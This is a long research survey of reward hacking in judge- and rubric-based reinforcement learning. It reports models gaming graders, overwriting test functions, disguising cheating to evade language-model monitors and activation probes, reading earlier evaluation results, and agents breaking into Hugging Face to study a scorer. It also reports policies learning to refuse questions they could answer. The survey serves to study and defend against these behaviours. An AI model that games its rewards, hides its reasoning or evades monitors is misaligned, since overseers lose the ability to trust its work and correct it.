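Real judges make mistakes even without a planted bonus. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They did two training runs per subject, one judged by GPT-4o-mini and the other by GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three gold judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then rechecked the answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in each subject.

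With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, to see what the policy had learned. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters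 gave similar medical results under GPT-4o-mini.

These rates probably overstate how much the policy had learned to exploit the judge. A judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently may reject it at one checkpoint and credit it at the next, which counts as new credit even if the policy hasn't changed. As real improvements become rarer, these inconsistencies would make up more of the new credit, which could explain part of the rise in these rates. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence that the policy got worse, although each setting had only one training run.

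The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but didn't state. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such mistakes. RuVerBench's strongest judges also accepted partial evidence, so a better judge makes this mistake less often but probably still makes it.

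Price is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on more than 90% of criteria in both subjects, and GPT-5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-OSS-120B. A developer also has to test the judge on examples not used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's agreement with human labels was 80% on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

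Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable the policy found those same answers without the rubric. For an answer $o$ to prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

per token, where $\pi$ is the policy's probability. It rises towards zero as the policy comes to answer as if it had read the rubric. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop.

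### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate gaps in the rubric from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

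On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. A taste for shorter answers may explain part of the panel's preference, but it wouldn't explain the loss in correctness.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. Criteria that do this carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and nobody retrained the policy with different weights to test whether they were the cause. A better judge reduced the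 damage. When the panel judged answers to medical questions without a rubric, overall quality had fallen by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On scientific questions, it had fallen by 1.65 and 0.31.

The two faults need different fixes. A developer can replace a judge that credits an answer for evidence that isn't there. But if the rubric has no criterion against false claims, a more accurate judge won't solve the problem, because it will still apply the same incomplete rubric.

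### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, but a policy exploits only a few of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. They also used a program to check the final answers independently of the judges.

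They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that earlier work had found could fool judges, such as stray punctuation, a bare claim to be correct, or text posing as an instruction to the judge. A policy can only learn such a trick if it happens to produce it and the judge accepts it. The exposure of a trick is the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,f$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step (here 256), $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy uses the trick, and $f$ is the judge's false positive rate on it.

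In an invented example, the policy uses one trick in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts half of them, giving the trick an exposure of 5.1 rewards per training step. Another trick appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of them, for an exposure of 2.3. If exploitation begins after about 500 rewards and the rates stay constant, the common trick reaches that point in about 98 steps and the rare one in about 217, even though the judge accepts the rare one more often. In the main experiments, tricks were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began.

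Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs and was the policy's most frequent trick in only two. Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with only two tricks, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other had either a higher frequency or a higher false positive rate. The trick with higher exposure took hold first in all six.

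A more accurate judge can be exploited more often. Fine-tuning one judge to verify answers raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Blocking a weakness didn't help for long. When Lyu and colleagues had a program reject the trick the policy had learned in one run, the policy learned another only 10 or 20 training steps later than it had learned the first.

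All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On easy problems, the more vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers early in training, so each accepted answer had an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. On hard problems, they accepted 19% to 23%, so the advantage was 1.7 to 2.0. An answer that tricks the judge therefore gets much more reinforcement when few honest attempts succeed.

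Lyu and colleagues mixed examples of the tricks into the original model's fine-tuning data because only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained one. Without these examples, the policy showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiments therefore show which of several available tricks spreads first, but not how a policy comes to produce one. A developer can estimate exposure before training from about 4,000 sampled answers, equal to about 5% of the answers in one of these runs, but only for tricks that are already known.

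### Dropping criteria during training, or stopping early

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a remedy that needs no extra judging. At every training step, the program ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria. With $m_k = 1$ for a criterion it keeps and 0 for one it drops, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the judge's yes or no. All answers to the same prompt get the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable. The idea is that a policy which learns to open every answer with a tidy summary, to satisfy a generic criterion such as "well-organized", can no longer count on that criterion at every step.

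GPT-4o-mini gave the reward during training. Every 20 steps, it and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from outside the training data. Without dropout, the two scores rose together on medical questions until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this divergence, although the gold judge's mistakes could have changed as the answers did. Late in training, the policy's answers had become less varied and more like templates.

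The table gives the gold scores for the largest policy, Qwen3-8B, at their peak and on average over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Criterion dropout raised the science score late in training by seven points, but most of the decline remained. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with none dropped. Smaller policies gained 1.7 to 5.3 points with the better setting.

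Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The policy trained on every criterion scored 67.5% on science at its peak, ten points above the best late average with dropout. The peak is the highest of about 30 readings, so it slightly overstates the policy's performance, but not by ten points. Finding the peak requires a gold judge, and the one used here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. But it only has to grade a few hundred answers at each checkpoint, not every answer in training. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford those checks or can't tell in advance when to stop.

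Dropout can't remove a fault that affects every criterion. A judge that accepts partial evidence throughout the rubric will still accept it on the criteria that remain. Criteria that repeat each other also weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and the program drops each with probability 50%, at least one survives 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the gold score further.

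### Attacking a rubric before training begins

RubricArmor searches for gaps in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

An attacking model writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality check confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

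The test used nine sets of paired answers, where the judge should score the better answer higher. With rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the question, the judge ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly. With RubricArmor's rubrics it ranked 77.1% correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a bad answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better wording and coverage.

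Three policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. The largest gains were for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge compares two models' answers. Its length-adjusted win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. The paper calls this indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the experiment didn't track the scores of a training judge and a gold judge during training, as the dropout experiment did. Repairing the rubrics takes several model calls per round for each rubric, but it is done only once, before training starts.

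Rubrics are especially easy to exploit when a question has no supportable answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 such tasks. In one, the model must give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents Covid-19, using only documents that report no prevention trials. The honest response is that the documents don't give a probability. But one criterion in a generated rubric gave its full marks for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response scored 36.

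Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. An attack counted as successful if it scored at least as high as the honest answer and made a claim that the task's answer guide prohibits. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics. On the 45 hardest tasks, the lowest rate for any model was 36%, while no attack succeeded against rubrics written from the answer guides. Telling the models to guard against overclaiming didn't close the gap.

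The rates depend heavily on which model decides whether a claim breaks the guide. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, three setups for this check gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The test is therefore better for comparing rubric writers under one setup than for estimating how often training would go wrong. The attacker was also a strong model that had read the rubric, whereas a policy in training normally has to discover the same gap by trial and error.

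### Judges related to the policy

Using the policy as its own judge avoids the need for a separate judge model, but the judge may miss the same errors the policy makes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B both answered school mathematics problems and judged the answers without a reference. In three of five runs, the share of answers it passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct didn't change significantly. The share of wrong answers it passed rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%.

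Qwen3-4B, a judge from another model family, also accepted 35% of wrong answers before the policy was trained and more than 60% afterwards, so the policy had learned to write wrong answers that were more convincing in general. The rate fell to 1% or less when Qwen3-4B had to solve the problem before seeing the answer, so changing the judging procedure helped far more than changing the judge model.

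A policy and its judge can sometimes share a base model without causing problems. In *Grad2Reward*, a 1.5B policy that judged itself against rubrics did about as well on four benchmarks as one trained with much larger judges. The rubric may help by giving the judge something to compare the answer with, which Gemma lacked. DRACO's agent also trained well as its own judge, although it grew more lenient. In ARCO, the answer check limits the jointly trained judge's leniency.

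A judge's mistakes can also make the policy too cautious. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges doubt a certain kind of correct answer, the policy learns to refuse questions it could have answered, and using a panel of judges doesn't prevent this if they share the doubt.

### From whole answers to agent steps

Almost all of these experiments scored whole answers. The finding about hard problems should apply even more strongly to agents, because they often fail at nearly everything early in training. If the judge accepts one attempt out of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5, whether or not it really succeeded. The imbalance in rubrics should carry over too, since checklists like Web-Shepherd's list subgoals to reach but no harms to avoid. An agent that must finish a task with missing information is in the same position as a model facing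 an impossible question. For example, if no passage gives the founding year of Tokarev's university, a rubric that requires a year rewards a guess.

Flattery and padding may matter less when a criterion depends on what the environment returned, such as test output, because the agent doesn't write that text. This doesn't help if the judge relies on the agent's own account. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that automatically revised an agent's instructions. After the program detected that the judge favoured certain terms, it changed the instructions so that every explanation opened with them. The score rose, although the explanations were no better. This happened without reinforcement learning, so repeatedly revising instructions against a fixed judge can be enough to inflate the score.

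Scoring each step, rather than only the whole answer, lets an agent earn credit for needless steps, as it can under TRCA. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up step scores is a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Crediting each step with the lowest of the scores still to come, instead of their sum, reduces the problem considerably, but one wrongly low score then lowers the credit of every step before it.

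Dropout would be harder to apply to some agents. It needs the same criteria for every attempt at a task, and it always keeps at least three. ARCO's criteria differ from one action to the next, and it writes only three per step, so there would be none to drop. DRACO's shared lists would suit dropout better.

Agents can also interfere with the evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents with file access could read the results of previous evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on the same tool-use tasks and found much more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3. A better rubric can't prevent this interference if the judge never sees the files the agent opened, so the developer has to restrict file access.

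Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tested judge rewards directly on agents that operate a desktop computer. Their 9B judge reads the whole trajectory, gives it an overall score $S^{\text{traj}}$, and scores each of its $N$ steps. The reward is

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k^{\text{step}}$$

They trained separate agents for the Chrome browser, presentation software and the operating system. They compared this reward with two other judges and with OSWorld's rules, which check the state of the computer. The rules also measured success on the test tasks, so a policy that got high scores from its judge without completing the tasks would have had a low success rate. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for two base models.

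| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained on the rules, with a standard error of 1.15. The rule-trained agents succeeded more often on the training tasks, so they may have learned details of the 12 to 24 tasks in each set that didn't help elsewhere. With Qwen3-VL-8B, agents trained with the other two judges scored about five points lower than the rule-trained agents.

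This is encouraging for judge rewards in general, but it is weaker evidence about credit for individual steps. In these runs the step scores affected the reward only through their average, and every step in an attempt got the same advantage. In a separate test with human labels, SeekJudge found only 33.1% of the wrong steps, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Averaging hides many of these errors, and they would matter more if each step's score set its own advantage. The success rates are also averages of measurements taken every 15 training steps, so they could hide a late decline like the one on the medical and scientific questions.

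## FaithMed and OpenAI's grading rule, and whether the judge should read the agent's reasoning

Developers disagree about whether the judge that sets an agent's reward should read the agent's reasoning. FaithMed, a July 2026 method for training medical search agents, judges each step's reasoning and action together. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, while separate monitors continue to read it.

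A variation on the Tokarev question illustrates the dispute. Suppose two agents make the same searches, learn the name of Tokarev's university, and then retrieve a passage with the founding years of several universities. One agent finds the right name in the passage and submits "1755". The other picks the oldest university without looking for the name and also submits "1755". Only the reasoning shows that the second agent guessed. But if the judge rewards a sentence such as "the passage gives 1755 for Tokarev's university", the second agent can learn to write that sentence and keep guessing.

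### Five stages of a medical search

*FaithMed* trains agents on medical exam questions and calculations. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then either searches a collection of medical texts or gives its final answer. When it uses a passage from an earlier search, it has to cite the passage by number in its reasoning.

The criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine. Clinicians helped design them, and a language model then applied 26 draft criteria to 300 sample attempts. The program merged criteria whose verdicts were strongly correlated, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that nearly all attempts met or nearly all failed. A medical expert reviewed the remaining 15, three for each stage.

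| Stage | Steps it applies to | One of its three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | The reasoning narrows the problem to a specific question |
| Acquire | Every search | The query keeps details that affect the answer, such as the patient's age group |
| Appraise | Every step after a search that returned text | Each cited passage supports the claim based on it |
| Apply | The same steps as Appraise | The reasoning considers whether a passage fits this patient |
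| Assess | The final answer | The reasoning names a tempting wrong answer and rejects it |

A step can fall under several stages. For example, the judge assesses a second search on Appraise and Apply as well as Acquire, because the agent already has results from its first search.

Eleven of the 15 criteria can be met only in the reasoning. Three others can be met in either the reasoning or the final answer, and only the one about the query's details concerns the action alone. FaithMed therefore couldn't hide the reasoning from its judge without changing the criteria. ARCO shows that a step judge can work with other criteria, since its judge scores an action in the context of the earlier steps.

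One question concerns a child with leprosy who has four skin patches. The trained agent notes that, according to a retrieved passage, the stronger treatment is for patients with six or more patches, and it chooses two drugs. The untrained agent chooses three, reasoning that leprosy is serious and that more antibiotics should cover more disease. A judge without the reference answer can see from the passage and the reasoning that the untrained agent ignored the patient's details.

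### Comparing steps that follow similar evidence

FaithMed compares each step with others the agent took in a similar situation. It puts all first steps on the same question in one group, and groups later steps together if the preceding searches returned nearly the same text. GiGPO, one of the methods in TRCA's experiments, groups steps in a similar way.

Let $J_m$ be 1 if a step meets criterion $m$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mu_m$ be the average verdict on that criterion among the steps in the group to which it applies. The step's rubric reward is

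$$r = \sum_m (J_m - \mu_m)$$

The usual comparison within the group turns this into an advantage $A^P$. The program then adds a small part of it to the outcome advantage $A^O$:

$$A = A^O + 0.05\,A^P$$

Suppose four of eight attempts give the right answer, so their outcome advantages are +1 and those of the other four are −1. If a step in a failed attempt scores one standard deviation above its group's mean on the rubric, its advantage is −0.95 instead of −1. This small difference limits what an agent can gain from reasoning that only looks good. As with *SWE-TRACE*'s rubric, the limit disappears when every attempt has the same outcome.

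The grouping has two side effects. A step that follows an unusual search result may have no other steps to be compared with, and its rubric advantage is then zero. The formula also does little to discourage an agent from answering without searching. If only one of the eight attempts answers immediately, its first step is the only one of the eight first steps judged on the Assess criteria, so its Assess verdicts equal the average and add nothing to its advantage. The Acquire criteria don't apply to that step, so it can lose rubric reward only on the Ask criteria, for example by not stating the question clearly.

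### FaithMed's results

The table gives the average accuracy (%) of two sizes of Qwen3 on seven medical tests. In the last two columns, the policy first learned to imitate successful attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

| Reinforcement learning | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, after imitation | 4B, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Right answers only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
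| Right answers and a rubric score for the attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Right answers and a rubric score for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Without imitation, adding FaithMed's step scores to training that rewarded right answers raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points. The paper's introduction gives 10.8, but its detailed results don't support that figure. After imitation, the step scores added only 1.1 and 2.1 points, so imitating good examples may provide much of the same benefit as the rubric. More than half of the 4B model's gain without imitation came from a single test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Imitation alone brought the same model to 57.8% on that test.

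In FaithMed, scoring each step worked much better than giving the whole attempt one rubric score. The differences are larger than those for step credit in DRACO's experiments, although both papers report only one result per setting.

The reasoning changed more than the accuracy did. The 4B model's score rose from 30.2% to 53.9% for Acquire, from 26.1% to 48.5% for Appraise, from 23.3% to 41.4% for Apply, and from 9.0% to 19.1% for Assess, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.6%. Another experiment with the smaller model left one stage at a time out of the reward. The score for the omitted stage fell by 3 points for Ask and by 8 to 9 points for each of the other four. Training evidently changes whichever parts of the reasoning the judge rewards. Accuracy isn't reported for this experiment, so we can't tell which changes helped the agent find the right answer.

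Better scores could mean better reasoning or just reasoning that the judge favors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the reasoning during training, and a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, rechecked its verdicts. Their average scores were 50% and 51%. If the policy had only learned quirks of the training judge, the second judge would probably have scored it lower. But the two models belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes, and the comparison includes no human verdicts. The two judges agreed on 80% of individual verdicts but only 71% for Acquire, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52.

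Some of the criteria are easier to fake than others. When the agent cites a passage, the judge can compare the claim with text that the agent didn't write. The judge has no such check for the criterion about rejecting a wrong answer, where the agent must show that it considered one diagnosis, found evidence against it and switched to another. An agent that immediately recognises the right diagnosis fails this criterion, but it could pass by inventing a first guess to reject. *FaithMed* acknowledges that a policy may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making some unsupported claims.

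### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out what a developer should document before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to evade the monitors that read it. Graders should still penalise a model that tries to exploit its test environment, but they have to detect this from what the model does.

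The concern goes back to the 2025 experiments in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking on coding tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs, and GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. But when training penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent, according to OpenAI's summary.

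An agent might write "I'll overwrite the tests" and then do so. If the judge penalises the sentence, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the tests alone or by omitting the sentence. As long as overwritten tests still earn the outcome reward, omitting the sentence scores higher. The misbehaviour then continues, and the developer loses the clearest sign of it.

OpenAI also found that training the reasoning to meet specific criteria may improve performance in the short run. FaithMed's higher accuracy therefore doesn't count against the rule, because OpenAI's objection is about what can still be learned from the reasoning after such training.

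FaithMed's agent has less to hide than an agent with a command line, because it can only search and answer. Its judge also rewards careful use of evidence instead of penalising bad intentions. An agent with a command line can tamper with tests or files, and its reasoning may be the only warning. But a doctor using a medical agent would probably read its reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, so reasoning that only looks careful could also do harm.

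A judge that reads the agent's reasoning may believe the agent's account over the recorded evidence, a danger Brodsky (2026) also raises in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. Human reviewers similarly tend to accept an agent's stated intent when its code comes with an explanation, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

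### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

OpenAI does use the reasoning for monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that covers all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Small programs called activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full record before a person decides what to do. In September, the system flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes. Because the system also used other evidence, this doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

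A monitor kept out of the reward still has some influence on training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that warnings during reinforcement learning help developers decide whether to continue or change a run. If developers kept changing the training until the warnings stopped, they might end up selecting a model that hides its reasoning. This pressure would be much weaker than that from a reward at every step, because people make these decisions far less often.

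The rule is worthwhile only if ungraded reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on tests in which researchers told models how to write their reasoning, for example without the word "chromosome" in a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers made models' ability to follow them more than ten times weaker.

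These tests measure whether a model can disguise its reasoning on request. They don't show what happens when training rewards a particular kind of reasoning, and FaithMed's reasoning changed a good deal within 300 training steps. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make systems easy to monitor are weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

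A 2026 paper by Drori and colleagues suggests that penalising bad outputs can make an agent's reasoning less revealing, even if the grader never sees that reasoning. A likely cause is that the same network writes both, so a habit it learns in its answers can spread to its reasoning.

### What happens when a monitor's alarms lower the reward

As a compromise, the agent could submit a short justification with each action for the judge to read, and the rest of its reasoning would remain ungraded. An experiment from November suggests that agents would learn to use the justification to persuade the judge.

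Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks where it could cheat. The model wrote no reasoning before answering, so the experiment tests whether a model can evade a monitor that has no reasoning to read. It doesn't compare judges that read the reasoning with judges that don't.

Their main task was programming. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but the policy could also pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten training runs.

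They then lowered the reward whenever a monitor, either the language model Qwen3 235B or an activation probe, raised an alarm. With either monitor, the trained model still learned to cheat in most runs.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing a random share of the true labels. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This fits the earlier point that random mistakes do less harm in training than a consistent bias.

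The rewards show how little the policy has to gain from the monitor's mistakes before cheating pays. Suppose an alarm costs 3 points, the monitor catches a share $a$ of the cheating, and it wrongly flags 10% of honest answers. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so the average rewards are

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest work: } 0.5 + 0.35\times 3 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25$$

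If the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, cheating earns 0.8 on average, which is less than honest work earns. If it catches less than 75%, cheating earns more. A policy that hides its cheating successfully a third of the time is caught only about 67% of the time, so it earns more by cheating.

The disguises Wong and colleagues found were simple. In the runs with a judge, 29% of the cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in the runs without a monitor, and 21% printed labelled test results, also compared with 5%. Each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so neither explains much of the evasion by itself.

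The disguises also worked on other judges. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the policy had never trained against. A stronger judge resisted them better. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the trained policy solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, apparently because comments justifying the cheating then persuaded it more easily.

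### Stronger penalties and more false alarms

A heavier penalty stopped more of the cheating but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest setup with a probe, the penalty was twice as large and grew with the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the policy learned to lower the score by changing its internal activity and ended up giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented this change in internal activity, but the policy could still cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping answers did not help when the monitor was a language model.

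In the standard setup, the probe's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of honest answers. With 256 answers per training step, nearly all honest at first, this meant about 13 wrong penalties per step. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend a lower threshold, which catches more cheating but raises more false alarms. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all.

This advice seems to conflict with the earlier illustration, in which five in six penalties fell on harmless steps, because missing a fault has different effects in the two cases. In these runs, unpunished cheating soon took over, so missing it did more damage than penalising some good answers. A harmful action that stays rare and earns no extra reward won't spread in that way, and frequent false alarms could then discourage more useful work than harm.

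Easier problems also reduced cheating, consistent with what Lyu and colleagues found. On the easiest set, only 60% of the unmonitored runs learned to cheat, and cheating became established about 70 training steps later on average.

Wong and colleagues tried their improvements on two more tasks. In one, the policy answered patients' questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggested. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could earn more reward by inventing details. The improved setups combined lower thresholds and easier problems with either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped the flagged answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the cheating rate compared with no monitor.

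| Task | Standard probe | Improved probe | Standard judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions | No reduction | −22.4 | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | No reduction | −9 | No reduction | −86.2 |

The probe did poorly on biographies because it caught 68% of invented details in its own training data but only about 30% of those the policy produced. The improved judge almost eliminated invented biographies without reading any reasoning, which supports OpenAI's rule. But Wong and colleagues knew what kind of cheating to expect on each task, and the policy was a single small model. A larger agent might disguise its cheating in ways that a judge could detect only by reading its reasoning.

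### Agents that investigated their own scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wong and colleagues describe the aim as retrieving the answer key. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

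For step judges, this is another reason to keep the agent from reading the criteria, the judge's instructions or earlier verdicts. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge does not stop the agent from reading them.

METR's finding doesn't show that step judgements cause such attacks, because the agents were taking an evaluation and the finding doesn't cover whether step scores were used in their training. It also doesn't show that a step judge would have missed the attack. A judge that saw only the actions could have marked the break-in as a failure under a rule against entering other organisations' systems, whatever the motive.

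The motive is harder to establish from actions alone, because breaking in to study the scorer and breaking in to copy the answers can look the same. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, points out that the investigators relied on other agents to search the records for harmful actions, and that they acknowledged the limits and biases of doing so. The investigators' conclusion also depends on how honestly the reasoning reflects what the agents were doing, and OpenAI's rule is meant to preserve that honesty.
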